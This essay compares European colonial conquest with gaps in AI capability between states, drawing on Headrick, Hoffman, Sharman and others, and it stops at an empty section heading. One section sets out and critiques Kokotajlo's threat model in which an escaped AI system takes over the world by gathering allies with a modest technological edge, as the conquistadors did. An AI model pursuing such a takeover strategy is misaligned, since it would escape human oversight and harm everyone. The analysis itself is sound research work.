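# What colonial conquest shows about gaps in AI capability between states

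## Technology gaps, empire and frontier AI

Between about 1500 and 1914, European states and the settler countries that grew out of them took control of most of the world's land. In some periods their tools were only slightly better than those of the people they fought, and in others far better. Economists and security analysts have begun to look back at those centuries to help them judge what one or two states could do to the others if they pulled well ahead in artificial intelligence.

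A technology gap is a difference between two states in what their tools, skills and organisation let them do, as distinct from their size or wealth. A country whose rifles fire five times as fast as its neighbour's has a technological advantage, which it would not get from owning twice as many of the same rifles. Technology and wealth are hard to separate in practice because wealth buys technology. They are even harder to separate for AI, where developers have improved their models largely by spending more on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run them.

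### Empire with and without annexation

In *Imperialism and Technology*, the opening chapter of *Power over Peoples*, the historian Daniel Headrick (2010) defines technology as all the ways people use the materials and energy around them to do more than their bodies can. He includes the skills and systems that go with a tool, so riding a horse is a technology and running is not. A superior technology gives its owners more power over nature, for instance to travel faster or kill more efficiently, but Headrick warns against confusing that with moral superiority. He uses "imperialism" to mean a strong state making a weaker society do its bidding by attacking it or threatening to, especially when the two belong to different cultures.

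A state can practise imperialism without annexing anything, since a threat is enough. Historians distinguish formal empire, in which the conqueror annexes and administers territory, from informal empire, in which it controls a nominally independent state through trade, debt, treaties or threats. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) is the standard account of informal empire. Gallagher and Robinson wrote that judging the British Empire by its colonies alone was like judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Between 1852 and 1877, for example, Britain did not govern the Boer republics in the interior of southern Africa, but they depended on British ports because Britain had annexed Natal and kept the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay. As late as 1913, less than half of Britain's foreign investment was inside the Empire. Gallagher and Robinson held that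 the two kinds of empire differed in degree, and that a country could move from one to the other, as India did.

*Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) traces seventy years of dispute over the term. Some critics doubted that mid-Victorian governments had pursued informal empire as a policy. The deeper objection was that "empire" may lose any precise meaning if it covers everything from outright possession to vague influence. Headrick's test of force or threat helps prevent this by excluding ordinary commercial dependence.

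### Frontier AI, diffusion and decisive advantage

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, have in mind systems that plan, reason and coordinate across many kinds of mental work, rather than narrow tools such as image recognition.

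Gaps close through diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that if commercial firms kept driving AI development and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones, AI could reach the world's militaries quickly, and a state that moved first would struggle to stay ahead. He compared the likely contest to the late nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals. His argument was about narrow AI and may not hold for general-purpose models that need enormous amounts of compute.

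The most extreme gap would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. People disagree about whether a lead in AI could ever become that large. Pruet and colleagues describe one camp that expects AI to improve gradually as resources grow, and another that expects jumps so abrupt that even a small lead would be decisive.

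### Three phases of European expansion

Headrick's first phase, often called the Old Empires, began in the early sixteenth century, when Spain conquered Mexico and Peru and Portugal came to dominate the Indian Ocean. Europeans met little resistance on the open sea, but closer to shore the Ottomans, the Chinese and the Arab states of the Gulf fought back hard and sometimes beat them badly. In Africa, the Portuguese failed to repeat Spain's success in America. By the first half of the nineteenth century, European expansion was bringing diminishing returns. The British lost in Afghanistan, the French took Algeria only with very heavy losses, and many attempts to enter sub-Saharan Africa failed.

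The New Imperialism began in the mid-nineteenth century. Industry and science had given Europeans and Americans steamboats, quinine against malaria and much better firearms, which they used to conquer places their predecessors could not. Headrick dates the end of this phase to the outbreak of the Second World War, though Europeans had made most of their gains by 1914.

In the third phase, since 1945, the Western powers (Headrick includes Russia) have tried to hold on to their colonies and dependencies, and failed. France, the Soviet Union and the United States each controlled the air over insurgents who had weak air defences, but lost to them on the ground. The Western powers lost control while their technology was still improving, which counts against the idea that power tracks technology.

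The phases are a simplification, and not every historian accepts them. Gallagher and Robinson doubted that British expansion fell into periods. In the decade from 1841, supposedly a time of indifference to empire, Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places. It also ruled India directly while relying on free trade in Latin America.

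Headrick cites the often-repeated estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. He took these figures from the historian D. K. Fieldhouse, who gave no source. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman (2015) recalculated both figures and got 83.0 to 84.4 percent for 1914. For 1800 he got 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of their claimed territory in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans really controlled, but he kept the 35 percent figure.

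That uncertainty affects how much of Europe's expansion can be attributed to industrialization. The totals include Europe itself, about 8 percent of the world's land. If Europeans held only that 8 percent in 1492, Fieldhouse's figures imply that they gained territory about five times as fast per year after 1800 as before. Using the top of Hoffman's range for 1800, the rate was only about twice as fast.

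The count includes the Russian Empire and former colonies such as the United States, so 84.4 percent is far more than European governments ruled in 1914. Several rival powers had divided that land among them, and none held anything like a decisive strategic advantage. But the count leaves out informal control, so in that respect it understates European power. Hoffman told Caltech Magazine, for *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), that really only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had escaped colonisation by 1914. Turchin, in a review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, replies that countries like China and the Ottoman Empire were not truly independent either, and points to the two Opium Wars. His point applies poorly to Japan, which Hoffman describes as the one non-European power, apart from the United States, that would dare stand up to European armies and navies.

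### Who reasons from this history now

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether we should expect a second Great Divergence if AI proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The term usually refers to the period in which industrialising countries began to grow much faster than everyone else. The paper leaves the question open because, it says, AI's future impact is uncertain. It instead compares countries by what can be measured, using data on investment, performance and use.

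| Measure | United States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | China, in second place: $9 billion |
| Share of the world's AI compute, May 2025 | about 74 percent | all other countries: about 26 percent |
| Large AI systems built by 2024 | 154 | world total: 331 |
| Best national model, 2025 | at the frontier | Israel, last of seven countries: 11 months behind |
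| Share of ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | 19 percent | all other countries: 81 percent |

The table shows that the American lead is largest in money and chips, smaller in finished models, and smallest in use. The United States has a twelvefold advantage in private investment, but the gap between the first and the seventh country is only 11 months, a figure the Council takes from a Microsoft report. This is a clock-time lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Even a short lead can matter a great deal if the technology moves fast enough, but these numbers do not show one country having the technology while the others lack it.

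The compute figure is also uncertain because its dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, and the investment figure omits state money, which came to an estimated $56 billion in China in 2025. Low-income economies accounted for less than 1 percent of generative AI use in 2024, partly because they lack electricity. The gap between them and the seven model-building countries resembles the first Great Divergence more closely than any gap between the United States and China does.

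The Council asks about growth and makes no claim about conquest or rule. It also sets aside the case of AI that could perform every human task, in which growth would reach 45 percent a year, according to an estimate it cites. The Council is part of an administration that wants to win, and its paper ends by defending the president's policies and refers to "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Under Headrick's definition, exports are imperialism only if they are backed by force or a threat. Gallagher and Robinson's history shows that trade and political pressure have often occurred together.

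Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI use the same history to argue instead that general-purpose advances and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons did, so AI's largest effects on security may be indirect. They cite Headrick's earlier book, *The Tools of Empire* (1981), for the point that steamships and quinine extended Europe's military reach, and add the marine chronometer and the telegraph as further examples. These examples illustrate the claim but don't test it, because nobody has compared them with general-purpose inventions that left the balance unchanged. They don't rely heavily on empire, though, and suggest that the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War.

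### What a record of conquest can establish

Headrick became warier of the lesson that others drew from his work. *The Tools of Empire* covered Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century, and in 2010 he described the temptation to turn "a contingent conclusion into a law of history". He wrote the later book to find out whether the nineteenth century had been a fluke. A reviewer in the journal Connections thought the later book seemed at first to undermine *The Tools of Empire*, and summed up Headrick's view of steam, medicine and weapons as "necessary but not sufficient".

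The evidence is weak for several reasons. There are few cases, and they are not independent, because the same handful of European states fought most of the wars and learned as they went. Conquests are also better remembered than failed expeditions. Anyone who studies only the successes will find superior weapons in many of them but won't learn how often superior weapons failed. Headrick partly corrects for this by including Afghanistan, early Portuguese Africa and the grassland peoples whom Europeans long could not subdue, but nobody has a full count of the failures.

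Technology also rarely changed alone. Spanish horses and steel arrived in the Americas together with smallpox. Hoffman points out that disease cannot be the whole explanation, since the peoples of Asia had the same immunity as the Europeans and still lost territory. Headrick attributes the British conquest of India more to tactics and organisation than to weapons. Hoffman would call those technology too. His definition includes training, supply and administration, on the ground that it must embrace "everything that made victory more likely". This breadth is reasonable, since muskets are of little use without drill, but if technology means whatever helped to win, the finding that technology won the wars is close to true by definition. The same problem arises with AI when writers include a country's talent, capital and institutions in its "AI capability" and then attribute the result to the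 models.

Historians disagree about whether Europe had an early lead. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that the innovations which changed warfare inside Europe were absent from the expeditions Europeans sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas. In his account, Europeans expanded before industrialization by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. He adds that the usual story often suffers from Eurocentric bias. The broad syntheses also have more ordinary faults. The *Connections* reviewer admired Headrick's book but found that it relied on English-language sources and covered too little of what indigenous people contributed to sustaining the empires.

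The verdict also depends on where the historian ends the story, a choice that Mikhail, reviewing Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, observes can shape the whole account. A history that ends in 1914 has Europe winning, but one that continues to the present includes the fall of its empires.

The colonial record can refute general claims about technology gaps, since one clear counterexample is enough, but it can't give a probability that an AI leader will dominate other states. The British defeat in Afghanistan refutes the claim that the better-armed side always gains control. Europeans already controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800, which refutes the claim that large empires required industrialization. Comparisons within one place are the most informative. Europeans wanted to enter the African interior for centuries but could not, then did so within decades of getting quinine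 and steamboats. Finance and European rivalry were also changing in those years, so the comparison narrows the list of possible causes but doesn't settle it.

The history can still help answer four narrower questions. The first is how large a gap had to be before it changed who ruled, given that Europeans took so much land with a lead that some historians can barely find. The second is which capabilities the gap had to be in. Mastery of the open ocean brought Europeans little power inland, and a lead in chips may or may not become a lead in anything else. The third is how long the gap had to last, since a lead of 11 months is useful only if its holder can act on it before others catch up. The fourth is who uses the technology, and how well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how armed forces assimilate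 it. But armed forces do not own the frontier models, which private firms build at a cost that Pruet and colleagues think may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country.

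## Conquests made with a small technological lead, 1500 to 1800

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued from three conquests of the early sixteenth century that an attacker can take over a large region without an overwhelming lead. He wrote the post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and was thinking of an AI system that escapes human control. His talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes the opposing view that such a system would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined, because it would start in a laboratory with almost no resources. Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers of the period, were counterexamples.

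### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Small forces conquered large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Europeans while he seized ports around the Indian Ocean.
2. The conquerors had better technology than their opponents, though not so much better that it explains the result. If Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico.
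3. Luck is a poor explanation for three such successes by men from one corner of Europe within a few decades. Kokotajlo attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests and which their victims had had no chance to learn.
4. An AI system with a similarly modest edge in technology and cunning might therefore take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

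Kokotajlo adds that the conquerors knew very little about the places they invaded and often fought each other. Cortés was defying the governor of Cuba, who sent a larger force to arrest him. Kokotajlo also says that he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

The argument changes when the attacker is a state. Kokotajlo treats the conquistadors almost as private actors, because Spain and Portugal sent them only limited help, and he needs them to be small because an escaped AI system would be small. The United States and China are already large enough to overpower a minor neighbour, so the relevant question is whether a modest edge in AI would let them dominate countries that they can't dominate by size alone. States also have more to lose than Cortés did. He faced probable execution if he turned back, which made wild gambles sensible, whereas a government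 that gambles puts its own cities and economy at risk. Today's governments have also studied one another for decades, while the Aztecs had never dealt with Spaniards before.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Other sources support these figures. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) puts the number of Spaniards at the end of the siege at about 1,000, less than 1 percent of the attackers, which implies more than 100,000 others. When Cortés reviewed his troops a month before the siege, he counted just over 900 Spaniards: 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and musketeers, and some 700 men with swords and shields. He then assigned more than 75,000 allied warriors to his three captains.

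The archaeologist David Carballo thinks the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire would have been impossible without native allies. In Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), he cites the historian Matthew Restall, who calls it a myth that Cortés toppled the empire with 500 Spaniards. Most of the attackers in 1521 were Aztec subjects who had changed sides. The most important other allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederacy east of the capital that had held out against the Aztecs for decades.

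Tlaxcala had nearly destroyed Cortés two years earlier, according to a HistoryNet article first published in the magazine Military History in 2007. Cortés marched into Tlaxcaltec territory with 300 Spaniards, 50 warriors from the Totonac people of the coast and 17 horses, and attacked a small party of soldiers he met on the way. The battles that followed are a fair test of what Spanish equipment could do with almost no local help.

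Spanish technology was far ahead of Mexico's, but the gap was narrower in battle. Steel, horses and gunpowder were all new to Mexico, where soldiers fought with wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass. Europe and Asia had had iron weapons and cavalry for well over a thousand years. But Spanish crossbowmen needed about a minute for each shot and musketeers a minute and a half, while a Tlaxcaltec archer or dart-thrower managed about six shots a minute. Armour kept most of the Spaniards alive, though many later swapped their own for the quilted cotton that the Tlaxcaltecs wore. Ammunition was the worst problem. An hour of hard fighting used up 400 to 700 pounds, and the porters could carry only enough for seven to twelve hours. Within days, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded.

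The Tlaxcaltecs could have destroyed the Spaniards, but chose to ally with them. The Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and would probably have defeated it within about twenty years. Its rulers were also divided, and one of them, Maxixcatl, withdrew his army from a campaign that a rival's son commanded. The Tlaxcaltecs had also noticed that Spanish guns and crossbows broke up their formations. Mexican armies all carried similar weapons, so the larger one usually won by stretching its line around the smaller. If 250 Spaniards broke the Aztec line, thousands of Tlaxcaltecs could attack through the gap. On this reading, Tlaxcala won the war with Spanish help, although Spain took the credit.

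Federico Navarrete (2021), a Mexican historian, gives the Spaniards a smaller part. In his account, battles began and ended with large infantry fights almost entirely between Mesoamericans, and the Spaniards fired their guns and crossbows during only one phase. Their horsemen usually charged only after thousands of allies had opened a way for them. The two accounts disagree about who made the openings and who exploited them, but in both the Spaniards needed allies to win.

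Cortés fought three major campaigns in central Mexico with roughly the same kinds of weapons, and comparing them helps to separate the causes.

| | Tlaxcala, 1519 | Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | Tenochtitlan, May to August 1521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 300 | about 1,300 | 900 to 1,000 |
| Allied warriors | 50 | 2,000 to 12,000 | more than 75,000 |
| Smallpox had struck the defenders | no | no | yes |
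| Result | near defeat, then alliance | Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds | the city fell |

Cortés had fewer Spaniards when he took Tenochtitlan in 1521 than when he lost it the year before. But he now had many more allies and thirteen small warships on the lake around the city, and smallpox had swept through it. The Spanish contributed the ships but needed local labour to use them. By Cortés's own account, more than 8,000 people worked every day for fifty days to dig the canal that carried the ships to the lake. So much changed at once that the comparison can't show which change was decisive, but it does show that Spanish weapons weren't enough by themselves.

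The campaign also fits poorly with Kokotajlo's picture of unusually shrewd diplomats. Cortés mistook the Maya conscripts he beat on the coast for typical Mexican soldiers, and he attacked the party that Tlaxcala had sent to test his intentions. In May 1520 his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and turned the whole city against the Spaniards. Cortés told his king that the massacre at Cholula, on the road to the capital, was a way of preventing treachery, but Restall thinks the Tlaxcalteca planned it. Cortés was good at recovering from his mistakes and won over most of the men who had come to arrest him, but other people's decisions saved him at least once.

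Cortés's allies also misjudged him. Mesoamerican conquerors usually took tribute from defeated cities and left their rulers and religion alone, but Spain wanted direct control. Carballo thinks this difference explains why the allies expected a better outcome than they got. Tlaxcala did keep some self-government for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. To protect Tlaxcala's privileges, its historians left out the early battles against the Spanish and portrayed their people as always loyal to Spain, so their accounts are as self-interested as those of the conquistadors.

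Cortés didn't yet rule Mexico two years after invading it, though Kokotajlo says he "ruled the place" by then. According to the Oxford University Press essay on the myths of the siege, the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were in the best position to take over the region when Tenochtitlan fell. The wars went on for another 26 years. Cortés didn't control his own army either. After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June 1521, tens of thousands of his allies went home, and they came back in July when the Aztecs were losing.

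### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo took his summaries of all three campaigns from Wikipedia. Historians' accounts support his figures for Mexico, so those deserve more confidence than his figures for Pizarro and Albuquerque.

Peru fits his argument best, because Pizarro had no large local army behind him when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Pizarro had promised to come in peace, but his 168 men ambushed the emperor's retinue, took Atahualpa hostage and spent months giving orders through him. The Inca troops nearby backed away, perhaps because they feared for his life. The Spaniards later murdered Atahualpa, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and ruled through puppet emperors.

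But Pizarro arrived just after Atahualpa had beaten his brother in a civil war. The war followed an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from Spanish settlements, which had killed the previous emperor and his heir in about 1526. The Spaniards also took far longer to win the empire than to seize its ruler. Manco Inca, one of their puppet rulers, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, though he could not retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully dominate the region until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

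Cortés had also ruled through a captive in Mexico, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma, but this worked for only about half a year. Moctezuma lost authority as he carried out Spanish orders, and his nobles eventually replaced him with his brother. A captive ruler is useful only while his subjects keep obeying him, and their obedience depends more on local politics than on the captors' weapons.

Albuquerque's campaign is the hardest for Kokotajlo's critics to dismiss, because neither plague nor civil war helped him and some of his opponents had more cannon than he did. He captured Goa and Malacca, a city-state with far more soldiers than he had. But he failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he had completed a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513.

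Like Cortés, Albuquerque relied on local allies, but his technological lead was mainly at sea. Portuguese warships were stronger than any others in the region, so their captains could usually choose where to fight and could supply forts besieged on land. The lead mattered much less inland. The historian Roger Lee de Jesus, whose work appears in Resenha Crítica's review of *The First World Empire*, studied Portuguese land warfare in sixteenth-century Asia. The Portuguese could not conquer and hold large territories in western India, whatever military advantage they had there.

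### Smallpox and disarray

Some readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that disease explained the American conquests better than technology or cunning. One of them, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African societies were no more technologically advanced than the Aztecs or the Incas. Unlike Indigenous Americans, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases.

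Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that in Mexico, Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and captured the emperor about a year before smallpox reached the capital. He also argued that if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent, a force that seemed able to beat an enemy 10,000 times its size had beaten one 1,000 times its size, which would still be remarkable.

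Barnett replied that a society that loses most of its people, including its rulers and commanders, may be unable to organise a defence at all, so it has far less than a tenth of its former strength. The two mainly disagree about what happens to a chain of command in an epidemic, but a death toll of 90 percent is too high for the war itself. Estimates for central Mexico put deaths in the first year at about 40 percent, and Kokotajlo himself came to think the early toll was closer to half.

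The timing of the epidemic is weaker evidence against disease as a cause of Cortés's victory than has been suggested. Smallpox broke out in Tenochtitlan in October 1520, too late to explain why Tlaxcala joined him. But by then the Aztecs had already driven him from the city, and he did not take it until after the epidemic. The disease also killed his allies, including the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatl, though it probably did more damage in the crowded capital.

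Kokotajlo conceded part of the point by adding a caveat that small forces could do such things "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. One of them appears to have been William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, which predates modern research on native allies. He should have kept the caveat, because Pizarro arrived just after a civil war and Cortés found subject peoples who were ready to turn on their rulers. Kokotajlo defended his view better against Barnett, by arguing that such disarray is common. A patient attacker can usually find a civil war or rebellion.

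Kokotajlo can also accept most of what historians say about native allies. In his talk, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process", in which an attacker starts small and each victory brings more allies for the next fight. Whether the Spaniards were using their allies or the allies were using them remains in dispute. If Tlaxcala used the Spaniards to win its own war, the fall of Tenochtitlan mostly shows what a local power could do with a little foreign technology. In that case, the evidence of Spanish dominance comes from the following decades, when ships kept bringing Spaniards and epidemics kept killing the local population.

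### Strong states and failed conquests

Sharman draws much of his case from Asia, where Europeans met large states that already had gunpowder. According to AEHE's summary of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans had "no general military superiority" in the early modern period. He finds that some European military innovations were missing overseas, including the massed musketeers, protected by pikemen, who came to dominate battles in western Europe. Europeans deferred to local rulers, usually needing their permission to open a trading post and accepting their terms.

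A lead in weapons could also disappear quickly. Japanese commanders learned of European-style firearms from Portuguese castaways and eventually built their armies around them, according to HistoryNet. Hoffman attributes European skill with gunpowder to the constant wars among Europe's rulers, and he gives that skill much more weight than Sharman does.

Kokotajlo rules out luck partly because the conquistadors did not fail often. When someone asked him about failed expeditions, he thought of perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas and starved. A more serious omission is North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs, who ruled Spain, committed many men and much money to wars and gained little, according to Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. North Africa was close to home, and the attackers came from the same two countries as the conquistadors. In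 East Africa, the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications. Three successes by Spain and Portugal are less striking when those countries' defeats are also counted.

Disease worked against the Europeans in tropical Africa, and Headrick's *Imperialism and Technology* blames it for Portugal's failure there. The Portuguese did establish themselves in Angola, but their control remained marginal into the twentieth century. Kokotajlo thought this explanation supported his argument, and he is right that if disease stopped the Portuguese, their failure does not show that their military lead was too small. But a lead in weapons is of little use to an attacker whose soldiers can't survive in the country he wants to conquer.

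Sharman's thesis is most convincing for land warfare in Asia and Africa. It fits the Indian Ocean less well, because Portuguese ships were superior there, and it fits the Americas poorly, because the Spaniards did not defer to Aztec or Inca rulers for long. He also plays down European advantages in finance and organisation, which mattered in India.

### The British conquest of India

The East India Company was a British trading firm with its own army. At Plassey in 1757 it sent about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000 troops of the nawab, the ruler of Bengal. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, had already made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. Mir Jafar held his men back during the battle, and the Company made him the new nawab. British gunfire, bribery and loans from wealthy Indian bankers all helped the Company win Bengal.

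Headrick's view that weapons mattered less than tactics and organisation fits the evidence, since Indian armies also had muskets and cannon. The southern state of Mysore even had war rockets, which the British copied. The Company's advantage lay more in how it recruited, drilled, paid and supplied its troops. It could train Indian soldiers in its methods, so it did not need to bring a large army from Britain.

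Bengal's taxes then paid for further wars. By the 1790s the Company had more revenue than any other power in India. It used that money, along with British control of the sea, to defeat Mysore, whose rulers had tried to build an ocean-going navy. This is the clearest case of the process Kokotajlo describes, in which a small force grows by absorbing the resources of the people it defeats. But the process took more than forty years, from Plassey to the fall of Mysore, and depended on the decline of the Mughal Empire, which had once ruled most of India.

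The Company fought the Mughals in the late 1680s, while their empire was still strong, and lost. It had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. Less than seventy years later, after Plassey, it chose the ruler of Bengal. Weapons and drill had improved by then, but the change in Indian politics as the Mughals declined explains much of the difference.

### Divided and united targets

Kokotajlo's ratios compare the invaders with the whole population of an empire, which makes the conquests look more astonishing than they were. Where the invaders had allies, the margin between the two local sides mattered more than these ratios. Suppose two neighbouring states have armies of strength 100 and 90, and an outsider arrives with a force of strength 15. If the outsider joins the weaker state, their combined strength is 105 against 100. If the two states unite against the outsider, it faces 190 and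 has no chance. Better weapons might raise its strength to 20, but it would still have no chance without an ally.

This arithmetic explains how an outsider can decide a war, but not why the outsider ends up in charge instead of its ally. Distance is probably part of the reason, since Spain could keep sending people to Mexico while Tlaxcala could not threaten Spain. The allies were also rivals of one another, and epidemics kept weakening them after the war.

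Europeans achieved far less before 1800 against large states that stayed united. China and Japan confined them to a few trading posts and set the rules there. A modest lead in AI would probably give a state just as little power to conquer a large, united country that has modern weapons, even leaving aside nuclear deterrence.

Civil wars and rivalries between neighbours of similar strength would offer better openings. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could gain an advantage through better software alone, for example in flying drones, analysing intelligence or attacking computer networks. A state could offer such software to one side in a local war. That side would have the same reasons to accept as Tlaxcala did, and it might become more dependent than Tlaxcala was, because a supplier that runs the models in its own data centres can switch them off. But if the United States backed one side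 in such a war today, China could give its own models to the other, whereas no other power could arm the Aztecs against Cortés.

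## How industrial technology made conquest cheap, 1840 to 1914

Before 1840, Europeans already ruled large inland territories in the Americas and India, but in China and tropical Africa they rarely got far beyond the coast. An army that went further had to haul its supplies upriver, survive unfamiliar diseases, fight people who outnumbered it and wait months for orders from home. By 1890, steamboats, quinine, breech-loading guns and the telegraph had eased all these problems. The tools arrived decades apart, so historians can sometimes see what one could do without the others.

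### Steamboats and the First Opium War

Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* explains that sailing ships had let Europeans control the coasts but were too awkward to take up rivers. A steamboat could travel against the current without wind, and one with a shallow draft could pass over sandbanks that would stop a warship.

Britain used steamboats in the First Opium War, which began in 1839 after a Chinese commissioner destroyed more than 20,000 chests of British merchants' opium. The first expedition had about 4,000 soldiers, and by 1842 Britain had about 12,000 British and Indian troops in China. The Chinese army officially had some 800,000 men, but they were scattered across the empire, and many carried bows, spears or matchlock guns.

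The best-known steamer of the war was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle ship belonging to the East India Company. It was 184 feet long but needed only about six feet of water, and it carried two heavy guns that could swivel. In January 1841 it attacked a fleet of war junks near Canton in water too shallow for the larger British ships, and one of its rockets blew up a junk. Two months later it went up a shallow back channel towards Canton, destroying forts on the way.

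British sailing warships could already wreck coastal forts, but the government in Beijing could tolerate such attacks for a long time. In 1842 steamers towed the fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, the capital's grain route. British troops took the city in July, and China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in August.

Usual estimates for the First Opium War are about 70 British killed in action and up to 20,000 Chinese killed or wounded. Disease killed far more of the British than the Chinese army did, including more than 400 on the island of Zhoushan in the second half of 1840. China had to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars, including 12 million for Britain's military costs. Britain didn't try to govern the rest of China, so the result was mostly informal empire.

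*Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of Headrick's 1979 article, calls the steamboat a major factor in the British victory. That seems right for the Yangtze campaign, but the British would probably have won at sea without steam.

### Quinine and the death rate in West Africa

Steamers took Europeans into the African interior before they could survive there. In 1832 a private British expedition took steamers up the Niger and lost 83 percent of its European members (Curtin 1961, *The White Man's Grave*). The government sent a better-prepared expedition in 1841, with filters to remove the vapours that doctors blamed for fever. The filters did not stop the mosquitoes that spread the disease, and 35 percent of the Europeans died. M'William, a ship's surgeon on the expedition, describes in *Medical History of the Expedition to the Niger during the Years 1841-2* (1843) how he steered his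 steamer down the river while the expedition's geologist ran the engine, because nearly everyone else on board was dead or helpless.

In 1854 another steamer, the *Pleiad*, went further up the Niger and its tributary the Benue than any Europeans had before. Its crew took quinine regularly, and nobody died. Europeans had known about cinchona bark, the source of quinine, since the seventeenth century, but British doctors had largely given it up by the 1820s because it did nothing for yellow fever, which they could not reliably tell from malaria. A surgeon from the 1841 expedition later worked out that six to ten grains of quinine a day gave the best protection against malaria. He stayed well in Africa while taking it, but came down with malaria in England after he stopped.

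Doctors also gave up two harmful treatments for fever. They had usually taken 20 to 50 ounces of blood at the start and more later, sometimes over 100 ounces from a body that holds about 180. They had also given large doses of a mercury compound, which dehydrated patients. Naval and colonial doctors in West Africa abandoned both treatments at about the time they took up quinine, so nobody can say exactly how many lives each change saved.

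| Europeans in West Africa | Deaths per thousand a year, before | Deaths per thousand a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy squadron | 65 (1825–45) | 27 (1858–67) |
| On shore | Enlisted soldiers: 483; officers: 209 (1819–36) | Officials: 76 on the Gold Coast, 53 in Lagos (1881–97) |

The figure of 483 makes the improvement look larger than it was. Tulloch's *Statistical Reports on the Sickness, Mortality, and Invaliding among the Troops* (1840) gives the same rate for Sierra Leone but lowers it to 350 after allowing for men who died in the Gambia. One detachment of 108 men landed there in May 1825, and 87 were dead within four months. Officials also lived more like officers than like enlisted men, and their death rate was about two-thirds to three-quarters lower than the officers' rate. Curtin says only that the reforms cut deaths on shore by at least half.

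The naval average covers years with very different death rates. Bryson's *Report on the Climate and Principal Diseases of the African Station* (1847) lists 204 deaths among 792 men in 1829 and only 20 among 965 in 1836. The 1836 rate, about 21 per thousand, came before the reforms, in a year without an epidemic. Yellow fever struck Freetown in 1829, and quinine does not prevent it. Some of the later improvement must have come from fewer epidemics and from new naval rules, such as anchoring at least a mile from shore.

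Quinine was also of limited use as a weapon of conquest. According to Margins' *Disease and Empire*, which summarises a later book by Curtin, death rates among European soldiers fell by nearly 90 percent between 1815 and 1914, but mainly in barracks, while soldiers on campaign in the tropics went on dying of disease as before. *Disease Mortality during Dutch and American Colonial Counter-Insurgency Operations in Southeast Asia* reports that infectious diseases still caused most deaths during active operations in the Dutch war in Aceh, in what is now Indonesia. Quinine made it possible to keep traders, officials and small garrisons in West Africa, but a large European army in the field was still likely to lose many men to disease, which was a good reason to recruit Africans.

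### Guns that let a few men stop many

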